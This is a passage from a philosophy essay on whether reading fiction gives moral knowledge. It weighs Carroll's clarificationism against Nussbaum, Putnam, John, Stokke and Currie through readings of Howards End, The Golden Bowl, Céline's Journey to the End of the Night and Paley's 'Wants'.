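Carroll describes the novel's central problem as "the appropriate coordination of the virtues of the imagination and of practicality". The contrasts support the conclusion that each quality is incomplete as a virtue without the other. Someone who sympathizes without ever considering what will happen next has a defective kind of sympathy, and someone who is efficient without considering how things are for other people has a defective kind of good sense. This is a claim about what the virtues consist in, not a prediction. The novel would be poor evidence for a prediction, since Forster decided what would happen to everyone. He could have had Leonard accept the £5,000 and prosper, and readers could still have thought Helen's plan reckless.

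Reboul thinks this conclusion is close to trivial. Aristotle would have said roughly the same about balancing imagination with practicality. She also doesn't see how the conclusion changes or sharpens anyone's concepts. If she is right, the banality argument succeeds against Carroll's own example.

The conclusion that people should be both imaginative and practical is close to trivial when stated on its own. But Baccarini reports that, for Carroll, the wheel also directs readers' attention to the much less obvious criteria they use in judging people. Late in the novel, Helen is unmarried and pregnant, and Henry won't let her spend a single night at Howards End. Margaret, who has already forgiven Henry an affair of his own, furiously reminds him of this and asks whether he can see the connection. Henry can't, though he is intelligent and knows the rules of his society as well as she does.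 A reader who wonders what he is missing may come away with a new test for moral imagination that isn't part of the conclusion: whether a person can recognise his own conduct when someone else does it.

Reboul's own positive proposal is close to this, and Carroll could accept nearly all of it. She thinks fiction fleshes out thick ethical concepts (those, such as cruelty or generosity, that both describe and evaluate) and makes readers less self-righteous.

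Baccarini extends the method from virtues to principles. Someone who thinks that all persons should be given their due may begin *The Merchant of Venice* with no objection to enforcing contracts. Then Shylock, a moneylender, demands the pound of flesh that his contract allows. This is a counterexample to the principle in its unlimited form, and Baccarini thinks that the play also helps audiences to reconcile the principle with another one, that people shouldn't judge lest they be judged. (Audiences may notice, too, how little mercy the Christians have for Shylock once they have won.)

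### Meno's slave and the production of knowledge

If readers supply all the judgments themselves, a sceptic can still ask what they have learned. Carroll answers with a scene from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates extends the drawing, and the boy sees that this makes sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which makes nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

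Socrates now draws a diagonal across the original square, cutting it into two triangles of two square feet each. A square with the diagonal as its side is made up of four such triangles, so its area is eight square feet. The boy counts the triangles and agrees. Socrates claims that he only asked questions and taught the boy nothing. He says the boy succeeded because his soul learned geometry before he was born.

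Carroll can do without the earlier life. He needs only the observation that in one sense the boy knew the answer all along, because he could work it out from things he accepted, and in another he plainly learned it that afternoon. Similarly, a reader of *Howards End* may have had everything she needed to see what is wrong with Helen's generosity, yet never have seen it.

This is a change from the 1998 essay, in which Carroll said that audiences don't standardly acquire interesting new propositional knowledge. The boy did learn an interesting new proposition, and Carroll writes of "knowledge production" in the 2002 paper. So from 2002 onwards he holds an acquisition account, at least for conceptual knowledge.

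But Carroll's position hasn't changed much. In the *Meno*, the boy's reasons for believing the answer are all his own. Socrates doesn't ask him to take anything on trust, and Carroll likewise doesn't think readers should take moral premises on trust from Greene or Forster. The remaining dispute is about readers who, unlike the boy, couldn't have worked out the answer from what they believed.

The boy's case doesn't support Carroll as neatly as he needs, because the boy never thinks of the diagonal. Socrates draws it, and without it the boy might have kept guessing lengths. Novelists contribute in the same way when they invent a Harry Lime or put Helen and Tibby in the same drawing room. Whether to call this supplying knowledge or eliciting it is partly a matter of taste. Eliciting seems the better word as long as the learner can check each step for herself once she has the drawing.

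Geometry is easier to check than a novel. Anyone who counts the triangles gets four, but two careful readers of *Howards End* can form different opinions of Helen, and they can't settle the matter by counting. Even the boy, according to Socrates, has so far only got true opinions, stirred up in him as if in a dream. He will have knowledge once people have asked him the same things many times and in different ways. By that standard, reading *Howards End* once and agreeing with it isn't enough for knowledge.

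### Too long, and not about anything in particular

Forster's novel is far longer than Thomson's one-paragraph violinist case, and Huemer thinks this difference weakens the comparison between novels and thought experiments. Because people can imagine only so much at once, the inventor of a thought experiment leaves out whatever isn't relevant and guides the reader closely to the conclusion. Novelists include any amount of unnecessary detail and seem to encourage the reader's imagination to wander. Their books are also open to competing interpretations, and Huemer finds any attempt to treat one as a single hypothesis hopelessly reductive.

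Carroll's reply is largely that philosophers and novelists have different audiences. Philosophers can be brief because they write for colleagues who already know the debate and are used to bare examples, while a novelist has to provide the background for everybody else. How much detail a story needs also depends on its subject. Readers can quickly grasp that someone is attached to a violinist, but Margaret's good judgment shows in how she deals with many people over several years, and a paragraph about her could only assert that she had it. To make their comparisons, Forster's readers need much of the detail that would spoil Thomson's example.

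The worry about competing interpretations is harder to answer, as Anna's walk past Martins shows. But philosophers also disagree about what Thomson's story proves. Some say it applies only to pregnancies that result from rape, since the person in the bed was kidnapped. Fiction is considerably more open to competing interpretations than philosophers' thought experiments are, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

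Huemer tests the comparison on Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists*, which ought to suit it. Möbius, a physicist, has made discoveries that could lead to terrible weapons, so he pretends to be mad and hides in a sanatorium to keep them secret. Two other patients turn out to be spies pretending to be mad, and he persuades them that all three must stay there for the sake of humanity. Then they learn that the director copied his papers long ago and is about to use them to take over the world. The play has few characters and one set, and Dürrenmatt attached a list of 21 points to it, including that any individual who tries to solve alone what concerns everyone is bound to fail.

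This sounds like a thought experiment with its conclusion attached, but Dürrenmatt's first point is that he starts from a story and not from a thesis. He adds that a story is finished when it has taken its worst possible turn, which happens by accident. Huemer thinks this reliance on accident sets the play apart from thought experiments, whose authors try to minimize it. A single imagined case also can't establish a claim about what always holds, though it can refute one, as *The Third Man* does. Möbius fails because the director of his particular sanatorium wants to rule the world. An audience can conclude that a noble sacrifice may be useless, but not that every such attempt must fail.

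Another objection is that philosophers design their stories to solve a problem and novelists usually don't. Reboul says that philosophers intend their fictions as arguments with a definite target, while writers such as Flaubert have explicitly rejected this view of their work. Philosophers can use a novel in an argument, but she insists that this doesn't make the novel an argument.

Carroll can point out that stories often reach people who already have the problem. Many people in 1949 had recently had to decide what they owed to friends and what they owed to everyone else, so they didn't need Greene to state the topic. Reboul is probably still right about what it takes for a work to *be* an argument, but that matters less for what a viewer can learn, because she can reason from Lime's case to a conclusion about loyalty whatever Greene intended. His intention matters if someone wants to credit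 him or the film with that conclusion.

It also matters when the reader does her reasoning. Vidmar (2013), in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, reports David Novitz's view that readers get hypotheses from fiction and then test them against the real world. Vidmar also agrees with David Davies that different kinds of claim need different kinds of justification. This distinction fits Carroll's examples well. A viewer who picks up from *The Third Man* that people in postwar Vienna sold diluted penicillin has to look that up. If she picks up the idea that loyalty has limits, she has already done some of the testing while watching the film.

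### What if there are no such characters?

A reader can learn to tell practical people from imaginative ones only if such people exist. In *Virtue, Situationism, and the Cognitive Value of Art*, Berger and Alfano (2016) ask what would happen to views like Carroll's if they didn't. Their question comes from a dispute about virtue ethics, which emphasises moral character where its rivals emphasise duties or consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Virtue Ethics*, 2003). According to the philosopher John Doris, virtue ethicists think an honest person must be honest in very different circumstances and repeatedly in similar ones, and that having one virtue should make her more likely to have others. Situationists such as Doris believe that most people aren't like this and that their behaviour depends a great deal on circumstances, including trivial ones.

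In the best-known experiment, from 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on jobs for seminarians or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded man whom a priest has ignored. On the way to give the talk, each student passed a man slumped on the ground, who was working for the experimenters. Only 10 per cent of the students who had been told they were late stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those who had plenty of time. Students who were about to speak on the parable were not reliably more likely to stop than the others.

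A clarificationist can reply that the students may have understood the parable perfectly well, since understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With only forty participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect of the topic. But Berger and Alfano's main point is about how much being in a hurry explained, not about the parable's failure to improve anyone. They argue that a novelist who wrote about a compassionate seminarian and a callous one would mislead readers about why one stopped and the other didn't.

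Berger and Alfano also cite more general figures. The correlation between measures of personality and behaviour seems to peak at about 0.30, while the correlation between features of the situation and behaviour is sometimes as high as 0.40. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behaviour that each accounts for, about 9 and 16 per cent. The situation predicts behaviour somewhat better, but each leaves most of the variation unexplained. Berger and Alfano acknowledge that psychologists have mostly settled on giving the two roughly equal weight. They ask only what follows if virtue is rare or non-existent, and don't try to show that situationism is true.

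If it is, the virtue wheel reinforces a mistake, because a reader who has studied the Schlegels and the Wilcoxes becomes quicker and more confident at sorting people into types that don't exist. Psychologists call this mistake the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by their character when the situation explains it better. Carroll can't reply that he promised only clarification and no new truths, because he says fiction clarifies knowledge, and nobody can know something false.

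This objection barely affects *The Third Man*. The claim that Martins may turn in a friend who sells bad penicillin to hospitals is about an act and its victims, and it would be true even if neither man had a settled character.

Carroll defends the wheel in a 2013 article, which Berger and Alfano discuss. He says that characters can show how people with a certain virtue *would* act, whether or not virtuous people *do* act that way, and so provide a standard for judging oneself and others. Odysseus can be a model of cunning even if nobody has ever been that cunning.

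This would fit with the *Meno*. What the boy learned about squares is true even though no square drawn in the dust is perfect. But geometry is useful to builders because their squares are very nearly perfect. If people who are honest or brave in one situation are only slightly more likely to be so in another, knowing exactly what perfect honesty is may help little in dealing with them. Berger and Alfano think it could even do harm. People may give up on courage if they think it requires them to be Odysseus. Or, in an example of Doris's, a man who is sure of his fidelity may walk into a compromising situation that he would have avoided if he had trusted himself less.

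How serious this problem is for Carroll depends on how far people fall short. A tendency too weak to predict what Henry will do on a given morning could still be obvious over thirty years, a span that novels often cover. Carroll also doesn't need his characters to be perfect. Margaret makes several bad decisions, arguably including her marriage to Henry.

Berger and Alfano propose that art teaches how character and circumstances interact, and they offer this as a possible friendly amendment to Carroll's view. In Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, the vain Sir Walter Elliot is very polite to an admiral because someone has told him that the admiral has heard of his good breeding. Alfano calls this factitious virtue, which means acting as if one had a trait because one thinks others expect it. In the television series *The Wire*, a former police officer, Bunny Colvin, says that the boys who sell drugs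 on Baltimore's street corners know exactly what everyone expects of them. He expects better of one boy, Namond Brice, who leaves the drug trade.

They hope that people who know how situations affect them will be better at resisting those effects. Their evidence is a study in which every woman who planned in detail how she would carry out a breast self-examination did one, compared with 53 per cent of those who received no extra instructions. The result is impressive, but those women had planned one specific act. It doesn't show that someone who has watched *The Wire* will act any differently.

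*Howards End* would support Berger and Alfano's argument as well as any of their own examples. Margaret tells her aunt that people like them stand on money as if on islands, while the poor are down in the sea. She has six hundred pounds a year and thinks her opinions are those of someone with that income. Leonard wants to read and listen to music as she does, but at a concert he worries about whether he will get his umbrella back. A reader who notices this can compare the characters again and ask how much of each Schlegel's imagination she would attribute to character, and how much to never having had to worry about an umbrella.

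## The Golden Bowl: gaining a skill of moral attention

On Carroll's account, readers finish *Howards End* with propositions about virtue, though some of these may be hard to put into words. Martha Nussbaum (1985) argues in *'Finely Aware and Richly Responsible'* that a novel can also give its reader an ability. She calls this ability perception, by which she means noticing which features of a particular situation matter and responding to them well. Her main example is Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* (1904).

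### A father and daughter on a bench

Adam Verver is a very rich American widower who collects art in Europe. His daughter Maggie marries an impoverished Italian prince, Amerigo, and then encourages her father to marry her friend Charlotte. She doesn't know that Charlotte and Amerigo were once lovers. Father and daughter go on spending so much time together that their spouses have only each other for company, and the affair resumes. When Maggie finds out, she wants her husband back without humiliating her father, and she never learns for certain how much he knows.

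To have real marriages, Maggie and Adam must give each other up. They come to accept this while sitting on a bench in the park of his country house, though neither mentions the affair. Speaking of her love for Amerigo, Maggie says that someone who loves as deeply as possible is beyond jealousy and that nothing can pull her down. The narrator suggests that Adam, as he listens, pictures a creature floating and shining in a warm summer sea, at ease above great depths. He sees his daughter as a grown woman with a passion in which he has no part, and he thinks more of what she has gained than of what he has missed. Nussbaum thinks that picturing her this way is already a moral achievement, and that a father who made the same sacrifice while thinking of his daughter as ungrateful would be doing something worse.

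Adam then remarks that if Maggie says much more, he and Charlotte will have to ship back to American City, the town for which he has been collecting art. He makes it sound like a whim, but Maggie understands that he is offering to leave for her sake. She sees him as a man of great ability and quiet will who could never be a failure, though she could have seen a deceived old husband whom she is sending away. Loving him tenderly and being proud of him become the same thing. She tells him that she believes in him more than in anyone, and they embrace without crying.

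### What "respect your father" leaves open

Maggie accepted this rule long before she sat down on the bench, and it doesn't tell her what to say. She could respect Adam by telling him about the affair, since a grown man is arguably entitled to know what his wife is doing. She could thank him for his sacrifice, or beg him not to make it. Each of these might be right with a different father. But Adam has tried to hide his sacrifice, and thanking him would make him an object of pity.

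A more detailed rule wouldn't help Maggie much. She can follow good advice such as "Don't thank a father who wants his sacrifice to go unmentioned" only if she has noticed that her father is making a sacrifice. Hole, in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, compares this to medicine, where doctors who know the textbooks thoroughly still have to work out what is wrong with a patient whose symptoms they didn't expect.

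Nussbaum wants to keep rules. In the 1985 essay she also discusses the Ververs' friends Fanny and Bob Assingham. Fanny notices everything but tends to lose sight of her own obligations, while Bob has firm opinions and notices very little. They do better when they talk a crisis through. Maggie combines attention with firm commitment on her own, because her settled sense of what she owes her father makes her look at him carefully. In *Literature and Ethical Theory* (2003), Nussbaum compares Maggie to an actress who has to improvise her role.

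### What a reader practises

Since the Ververs avoid saying what they mean, the reader has to work out what each of them knows, what each suspects the other of knowing, and what each is pretending not to know. James's long sentences qualify an impression almost as soon as they give it, so the reader also has to keep revising her interpretation. If she follows closely, she will notice that Adam's remark about American City, which a hurried reader will take for a joke, puts his offer in a form that Maggie can accept without thanking him. The reader also needs some affection for both characters, or their tact will look like evasion.

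According to Nussbaum, a person who reads like this learns about moral attention and also gives it to Adam and Maggie. Sometimes the reader has to look away, as Maggie does. Late in the novel, after constantly watching her unhappy husband, Maggie buries her face at a window seat. Nussbaum thinks readers can recognise with Maggie that love requires people not to see too much.

Nussbaum describes readers of James as "developing and exercising moral faculties of perception and emotion". Anyone who understands the scene has exercised these faculties, but an acquisition account requires that readers have also developed them into something they didn't have before.

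### Underivable, but is it new?

The argument for acquisition is that a reader could accept every true moral principle and still miss what Adam is doing. If a friend explains it, she will know about Adam, but she may miss the next disguised offer someone makes her. She lacks an ability, and she can't infer an ability from her beliefs the way the theatregoer inferred a conclusion about her neighbourhood. If the reader can recognise such offers after finishing *The Golden Bowl*, then on this argument that ability can't have come from her old beliefs.

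However, the reader may have had such an ability before she opened the novel, just as a swimmer who crosses an unfamiliar lake already knew how to swim. The argument shows that what she has is an ability, but it doesn't establish when she acquired it.

Hole doubts that perception is as independent of principles as Nussbaum claims. If Maggie just sees, without inference, that thanks would hurt her father, Hole thinks Nussbaum can't explain why this counts as knowledge, or how two people who saw different things could settle who was right. Hole prefers the alternative that Maggie is applying what she knows about pride and fathers so quickly that it feels like seeing. Hole's example is a wrestler, Milo, who at first has to reason about what to eat and eventually just sees that the white meat is right for him and the doughnut is wrong.

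If Hole is right, each of Maggie's perceptions is derivable after all, which fits Carroll's view. But Milo has still gained the ability to pick out the right food quickly and without effort, which none of his principles about diet gave him. So a person can gain a new skill in reaching conclusions even when all of those conclusions are derivable.

A clarificationist can answer more directly that fiction can refine attention only in readers who already care about fathers, daughters and tact. A reader who saw nothing painful in being pitied would see only two people on a bench talking about a sea voyage. Carroll defines understanding as a capacity to apply what one knows, so he can count a finer sense of tact as clarification.

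Nussbaum considers the objection that a person who is obtuse in life will also be an obtuse reader, in a passage that Cowden (2017) uses as an epigraph in *Involvement Without Panic*. She grants that people need some moral development before they can see anything in a novel. But she thinks most people can read novels better than they can read themselves, because jealousy and self-interest distort their view of their own lives, and a novel isn't about their lives.

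Having nothing at stake explains how readers can practise moral attention, but it also makes the practice less likely to carry over. A reader who sees clearly for this reason may stop doing so when her own father is involved. This explanation also sounds as if she already had the ability and only needed the obstacles removed. Nussbaum is suitably modest about the carry-over in 2003, when she says that readers exemplify virtues which they may then "at least aim at" in their own lives.

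Still, a person can care about tact without being tactful. Many kind people would have made the mistake of thanking Adam warmly. The clarificationist is right that a reader must already care about tact, but a reader who started with only good intentions and finished with some of Maggie's judgement would have acquired a skill.

Caring might not have to come first. In a passage quoted in *The Morality of Middlemarch*, the novel's author, George Eliot, says that a great artist's picture of human life "surprises even the trivial and the selfish" into attending to something apart from themselves. She calls this attention the raw material of moral sentiment, so on her view some readers may attend before they care. They may not keep attending once the surprise wears off.

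People can also use attention without care to do terrible things. In *Seduced Into Caring*, Clifton (2013) gives the example of Humbert Humbert, the narrator of Nabokov's *Lolita*, who is as observant as anyone in James. Humbert sees at once that his prospective landlady is a lonely widow hoping for a husband, and he exploits this to get near her young daughter. In the terms of Nussbaum's title, he is finely aware but not richly responsible. Maggie differs from him in her love and sense of obligation, which a clarificationist expects readers to already have. So a reader might gain a real skill from James, but it might be her upbringing that makes the skill a moral one.

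### Telling a new skill from an old one at work

A person may read the scene on the bench brilliantly because she was already good at moral attention, in which case her reading is no evidence that she gained anything. Her feeling of having worked hard is no evidence either, since the scene can be demanding to read whether or not reading it improves her skill.

Better evidence would come from testing the reader before and after the novel, using situations that involve people unlike the Ververs, and comparing her with similar readers who had spent the same weeks on something else. Suppose she now notices disguised offers that she used to miss, and the others don't. She may have gained an ability, or she may be trying harder. To find out, one could tell the others to watch for what people are avoiding saying. If they then do as well as she does, they already had the ability and needed a reminder,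 which would favour Carroll. If they try as hard as she does and still miss what she sees, that would favour Nussbaum. It would also help to test her again months later, in a situation where she stood to lose something by seeing clearly.

Nussbaum doesn't offer a comparison of this kind. She describes what it takes to follow James, which is good evidence that readers exercise an ability but weak evidence that they gain one. Clifton quotes the philosopher Gregory Currie's 2013 complaint that people who believe in literature's improving effects "don't even think that evidence comes into it". Clifton finds the existing psychological research more useful than Currie does, but doubts that a single novel can have the effect Nussbaum wants. He compares reading to athletic training and thinks the benefits come from making fiction a large part of one's life.

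This is plausible, since nobody becomes a pianist by learning one sonata, but it makes the effect harder to test. People who read James for thirty years differ from other people in many ways, and they may have started reading him because they were already attentive.

Clifton also raises what he calls the problem of application. A skill won't improve anyone's moral reasoning unless she knows when to use it. For example, a reader of *The Golden Bowl* who begins searching her father's every remark for a hidden sacrifice has not become more tactful.

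### Maitzen's case for Middlemarch

Maitzen (2006), in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*, accepts that how a novelist writes can matter morally but thinks Nussbaum chose the wrong novelist. James keeps so close to what his characters notice, and withholds his own verdict so completely, that readers have little to check their judgements against. They have argued for a century about who in *The Golden Bowl* is good. Many find the prose impenetrable, and it is hard to see what skill they could be practising. Maitzen also thinks ethics requires decisions, and that a person who values perception above everything may never reach one.

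Her worry about judgement fits the scene on the bench better than her worry about indecision, which doesn't apply because the two people there make a painful choice quickly and well. In Charlotte's absence, her husband and stepdaughter arrange her removal to America with exquisite consideration for each other and none for her. James later has Maggie hear the anguish in Charlotte's voice, but he leaves readers to decide what it implies about the bargain. Someone who had learned to attend exactly as Maggie does on the bench might never consider that question.

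In Eliot's *Middlemarch* (1871–72), the idealistic Dorothea has married Casaubon, a dry scholar much older than she is, and readers have followed her disappointment at length. The narrator starts another sentence about her, breaks off to ask "but why always Dorothea?" and turns to her husband. In a different chapter, the narrator describes a polished steel surface with scratches running in every direction. When someone holds a candle to it, the scratches appear to form circles around the flame. The narrator explains that the scratches stand for events and the candle for a person's egoism.

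Maitzen's best example is the scene in which Casaubon learns that his heart may soon kill him. The narrator first watches him from outside, as a black figure pacing among yew trees. She then uses "we" to describe how people sometimes feel the truth of a commonplace, and finally "I", in "I must die—and soon". As the pronouns change, readers go from observing a man they have good reason to dislike to sharing his fear. They are practising leaving their favourite's point of view for someone else's, and the narrator has explained why they need to. This practice helps with Clifton's problem of application, because a reader who did the same in *The Golden Bowl* would consider Charlotte's point of view fairly quickly.

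Like Nussbaum, Maitzen argues from the text and not from tests of readers, but more people could probably learn from Eliot's method. It is less clear that they would learn anything new. The more the narrator explains, the more her lessons consist of propositions, and most readers already believe that other people have inner lives and that everyone dies. Casaubon had presumably believed for decades that he would die, but Eliot says that feeling the truth of such a commonplace is quite different from "what we call knowing it". Coming to feel the truth of what one already believes is close to what Carroll means by clarification. Readers might also gain something new, a readiness to consider the inner life of a disagreeable colleague later, without a narrator's prompting.

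Nussbaum doesn't object to explicit reflection. In 2003 she argued that novels need ethical theory as an ally, partly because readers are usually drawn to characters like themselves. She looks to philosophers for much of what Maitzen finds in Eliot's narrator. Eliot's reflections reach readers while they are still thinking about Casaubon, but a philosopher's are more independent because the philosopher didn't create the character.

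## Céline and Grace Paley: gaining new possibilities and new questions

A reader who became more tactful through *The Golden Bowl* would have gained a skill, but it is hard to show she didn't already have it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam and the philosopher of literature Eileen John describe more definite gains. Putnam thinks a novel showed him a way of seeing the world that he doesn't share, and John thinks a short story can lead readers to work on a concept they use every day.

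### The world according to Bardamu

Louis-Ferdinand Céline's first novel, *Journey to the End of the Night* (1932), follows Ferdinand Bardamu, who joins the French army on an impulse and spends the rest of the book trying to escape his circumstances. He gets away from the front, falls ill in colonial Africa, works at the Ford plant in Detroit and becomes a doctor in a Paris suburb where patients seldom pay him. Nearly everyone he meets is cruel, frightened or after money, and he draws general conclusions as he goes. Nelson's *Céline* (2015) opens with one of them, that the world's sadness has different ways of reaching people, "but it seems to succeed nearly every time".

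Putnam discusses the novel in his essay "Literature, Science, and Reflection" (1978). Fasula quotes the passage at length in *La philosophie de la littérature de Jacques Bouveresse*. Putnam says that he learns from Céline to see the world as it looks to someone who is certain that love does not exist and that all human beings are hateful. He sees how plausible this view is, what things would be like if it were true, and how anyone could come to believe it. He doesn't learn that the view is true, and he is sure that it isn't. He calls what he learns "knowledge of a possibility" and "conceptual knowledge".

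Most readers already knew that cynics exist and could have stated the cynic's opinion in a sentence, but they may not have known how he deals with the evidence against him. Suppose a reader's neighbour drives an old man to hospital every week. She thinks this is plain kindness, and assumes that a cynic would have to overlook it or lie about it. After several hundred pages of Bardamu, she can supply the cynic's explanation herself. The neighbour is bored, or likes the thanks, or hopes to get the old man's flat. She needn't believe any of this to see that the cynic has the same facts as she does and can explain them all.

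She could have derived each of these explanations from things she already accepted, since she knew that people like thanks and that some of them want flats. In that sense she resembles the slave in the *Meno*, who could in principle have thought of the diagonal without Socrates. But Socrates had to add only one line, whereas Céline's outlook consists of hundreds of small interpretations, and a reader who thought it absurd had no reason to start making them. So she could have derived the possibility, but her familiarity with it looks more like a new ability, because it lets her guess what a cynic would make of a case that isn't in the book.

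Céline also includes characters who fit the outlook badly. In Africa, a sergeant called Alcide has signed on for extra years at a miserable post to pay for his orphaned niece's education. Bardamu watches him sleep and thinks that he looks like anyone else, and that it would be useful to have a way to tell good people from bad. In Detroit, a woman called Molly loves and supports Bardamu, and he leaves her anyway. Alcide is a counterexample to the bare claim that love doesn't exist, but a careful reader learns how someone can notice and admire such people and still be a cynic.

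It is less obvious that any of this is *moral* knowledge. "Someone could see the world like this" is not a moral claim, though it can affect moral judgments. A reader who thought her bitter uncle was lying about everyone else to excuse his own meanness may now think he believes every word, and be fairer to him. She may also become a little more like him. Céline's talent for making contempt look reasonable was not harmless, since within a few years of the novel he was publishing violently antisemitic pamphlets.

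Fasula reports that the French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse noticed Putnam hesitating, because Putnam also says that a hypothesis does not count as knowledge until someone has tested it. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about knowing that an outlook is possible and the second is about knowing that it is true. A third, intermediate claim is that the world looks this way to actual cynics. A reader who has never known a cynic has only Céline's word for that.

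### "You'll always want nothing"

The narrator of Paley's *Wants*, a story of a few pages from the early 1970s, is sitting on the steps of a library when she sees her ex-husband and greets him with "Hello, my life". They were married for twenty-seven years. She has come to return two Edith Wharton novels that are eighteen years overdue, and he follows her inside to explain why the marriage failed. He always wanted a sailboat and has now put money down on one. He says it is too late for her, because "You'll always want nothing." Personal Anthology's *‘Wants’ by Grace Paley* (2023) recounts how she pays the fine, borrows the same two books and sits back down on the steps to consider her wants.

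The narrator finds that she wants several things. She wants to be a different person, such as the woman who brings these books back in two weeks, or the effective citizen who changes the city's schools. She had promised her children that she would end the war before they grew up and, according to an introduction to the story in the magazine Electric Literature, she mourns having failed to keep that promise. She also wanted to have been married forever to one person, either her ex-husband or her present husband.

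In *Reading Fiction and Conceptual Knowledge* (1998), John uses the story to argue that fiction can lead readers to work on a concept, here the concept of wanting. The narrator and her ex-husband disagree about what counts as wanting something. More facts about her wouldn't settle the quarrel, since he lived with her for twenty-seven years and knows most of them. A reader who takes a side, or tries to and can't, also has to think about what counts as wanting.

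The ex-husband thinks people who want something can name it, and they save up for it and take steps to get it. This view is plausible. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. The narrator does poorly by this standard. Someone who badly wanted to return library books within two weeks would be unlikely to keep them for eighteen years, and nobody can take steps towards having had a different past.

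Many readers will still feel that he is wrong about her, and they can ask why. Perhaps wanting to be a certain kind of person shows itself in regret as well as in effort. Perhaps she has wishes rather than wants, and he is wrong to think that only wants matter. Or perhaps she has been taking steps and he hasn't noticed. At the end of the story she decides to take the two books back. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of ‘Wants’ by Grace Paley* (2025) treats this as an effort to become a different person and as her way of putting the marriage behind her, just as the sailboat is his way of doing so.

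The reader has had the concept of wanting since she was small, but she lacked a question about it. Before reading the story, she might have said that people who want things go after them. She might also have said that her mother always wanted to travel, although her mother never applied for a passport. She already held both beliefs and could have discovered at any time that they conflicted. When she adjusts one belief to fit the other, she is doing what Carroll describes, and *Wants* is a very good example of clarification.

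The question itself is harder to classify, because it isn't a conclusion and so can't follow from anything Paley's reader believed. People can hold conflicting beliefs all their lives without asking it. She has gained something when she starts to ask, though she doesn't yet know anything new. If she then distinguishes wanting to *get* something from wanting to *be* someone, and finds that this makes sense of her mother, she has also gained a new distinction.

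Gregory Currie, who doubts that literature improves its readers, would call this new knowledge and say the same of all Carroll's examples. In *Cracks in the glass* he argues that people form new beliefs by connecting old ones, a point already raised about the theatregoer at *A Raisin in the Sun*, and also by restating an old belief using a new concept. He concludes that clarificationism is a version of the view that fiction gives people new knowledge, rather than an alternative to it. But the two views can still differ over what supports a new belief, and here the only support is the reader's own sense of when to say that a person wants something.

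Her answer matters morally because her ex-husband's remark is an accusation. The narrator compares his remarks of this kind to a plumber's snake that works its way through her ear and halfway to her heart. If his idea of wanting is correct, he has been blunt but accurate about a woman who let her life go by. But his idea may be too narrow, in which case he has spent much of a long marriage blaming her for not wanting the sort of thing he wanted.

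### What a novelist's word is worth

Céline could have Bardamu meet as many scoundrels as it took to support his view of life. A poll whose respondents were chosen this way would be unreliable. Paley could give the ex-husband a sailboat rather than a sick sister to support, because a sailboat makes him look shallower. If the author selects every case, it is fair to ask why a belief the reader forms in response should count as knowledge.

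Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, makes one part of this worry precise. A defeater takes away the justification a person would otherwise have for a belief. Some defeaters are reasons to think the belief is false. If you learned at school that Julius Caesar died in 44 BC, a newspaper report of new evidence for 43 BC is a defeater of this kind. Others, called undercutting defeaters, are reasons to doubt that the grounds for the belief support it. If you find out that your history teacher was incompetent, you can no longer rely on the teacher for the date, though it may still be correct.

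Stokke argues that a work's being fiction is an undercutting defeater for any belief that rests on a statement in it. A reader of Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall* gathers that Thomas Cromwell's father was called Walter. This is true, and Mantel didn't get it right by accident. But novelists make up many of their statements, perhaps most of them, even about real people, as in *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*. Stokke thinks that if the reader has no idea whether *Wolf Hall* keeps to the historical record, she isn't justified in believing what she read about Walter. She needs something to defeat the defeater, such as knowing that the book is a realistic historical novel. Readers very often know something of this kind, so they often learn facts from novels, but never from the novel alone.

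On his account, hearing something from another person is different. Some philosophers think we need independent evidence before we believe what people tell us, but even they don't hold that being told something *reduces* your justification for believing it.

Bardamu's remark about the world's sadness is a statement in a novel, so Stokke's principle applies to a reader who believes it because she read it there. It's hard to see what could justify her belief in the way that evidence of Mantel's research would help justify a belief about Cromwell's father. Evidence that Céline meant what Bardamu says would show only that he was sincere, and he couldn't have looked up what people owe one another in an archive. The reader needs evidence for the claim itself, from her own life or somewhere else outside the book. Stokke doesn't draw this conclusion, but his argument gives Carroll some support about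 moral statements, since whatever justifies them has to come from outside the fiction.

It does much less damage to Putnam's or John's account. Putnam doesn't believe Bardamu's generalisations, so he has no belief to be defeated, and no sentence in "Wants" states what wanting is. Stokke restricts his principle to statements within a work and takes no position on lessons that readers draw from a whole story, such as that greed leads to unhappiness in *A Christmas Carol*. And an invented case is enough to teach what a concept covers, as Carroll told the sceptics who complained that novelists have no evidence.

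Currie's doubts go further, because he questions whether novelists portray minds accurately. He imagines a ski instructor who has no film of a champion and shows his pupils a cartoon instead. The cartoon is slow and clear, but the pupils can't tell whether its details come from skiing or from the instructor's ideas about skiing. Currie thinks novelists are in the instructor's position when they describe the subtlest workings of the mind. His example is Adam Verver's picture of his daughter as a creature floating in a summer sea. He sees little reason to believe that such an image helps anyone treat a daughter well, and suspects that readers mistake the passage's emotional power for truth, which he calls the illusion of insight.

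He also cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which participants read an account of a crime and then recommended a sentence. The account included false details that made the crime seem worse, which the researchers had printed in red and clearly marked as false. Participants who had to search for digits while they read still tended to recommend longer sentences than people who had never seen the false details. Currie follows the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber in thinking that it takes effort to keep falsehoods out of one's beliefs, and that people don't make the effort when a subject hardly affects them, as is the case with most fiction. Currie suggests that difficult prose may distract readers much as the digits did.

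This last step is speculative. Someone who rereads a sentence of James three times to work out what Adam means may be more on her guard than usual. But the experiment is awkward for Putnam, who supposes that a reader can enter Bardamu's outlook without adopting it. If Currie is right, the reader may keep some of that outlook and trust her neighbour slightly less without knowing why. In *Art doesn't make us better humans*, Currie accepts that fiction can give people all sorts of knowledge but says there is no evidence that it can give them moral knowledge.

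### Would a memoir have done as well?

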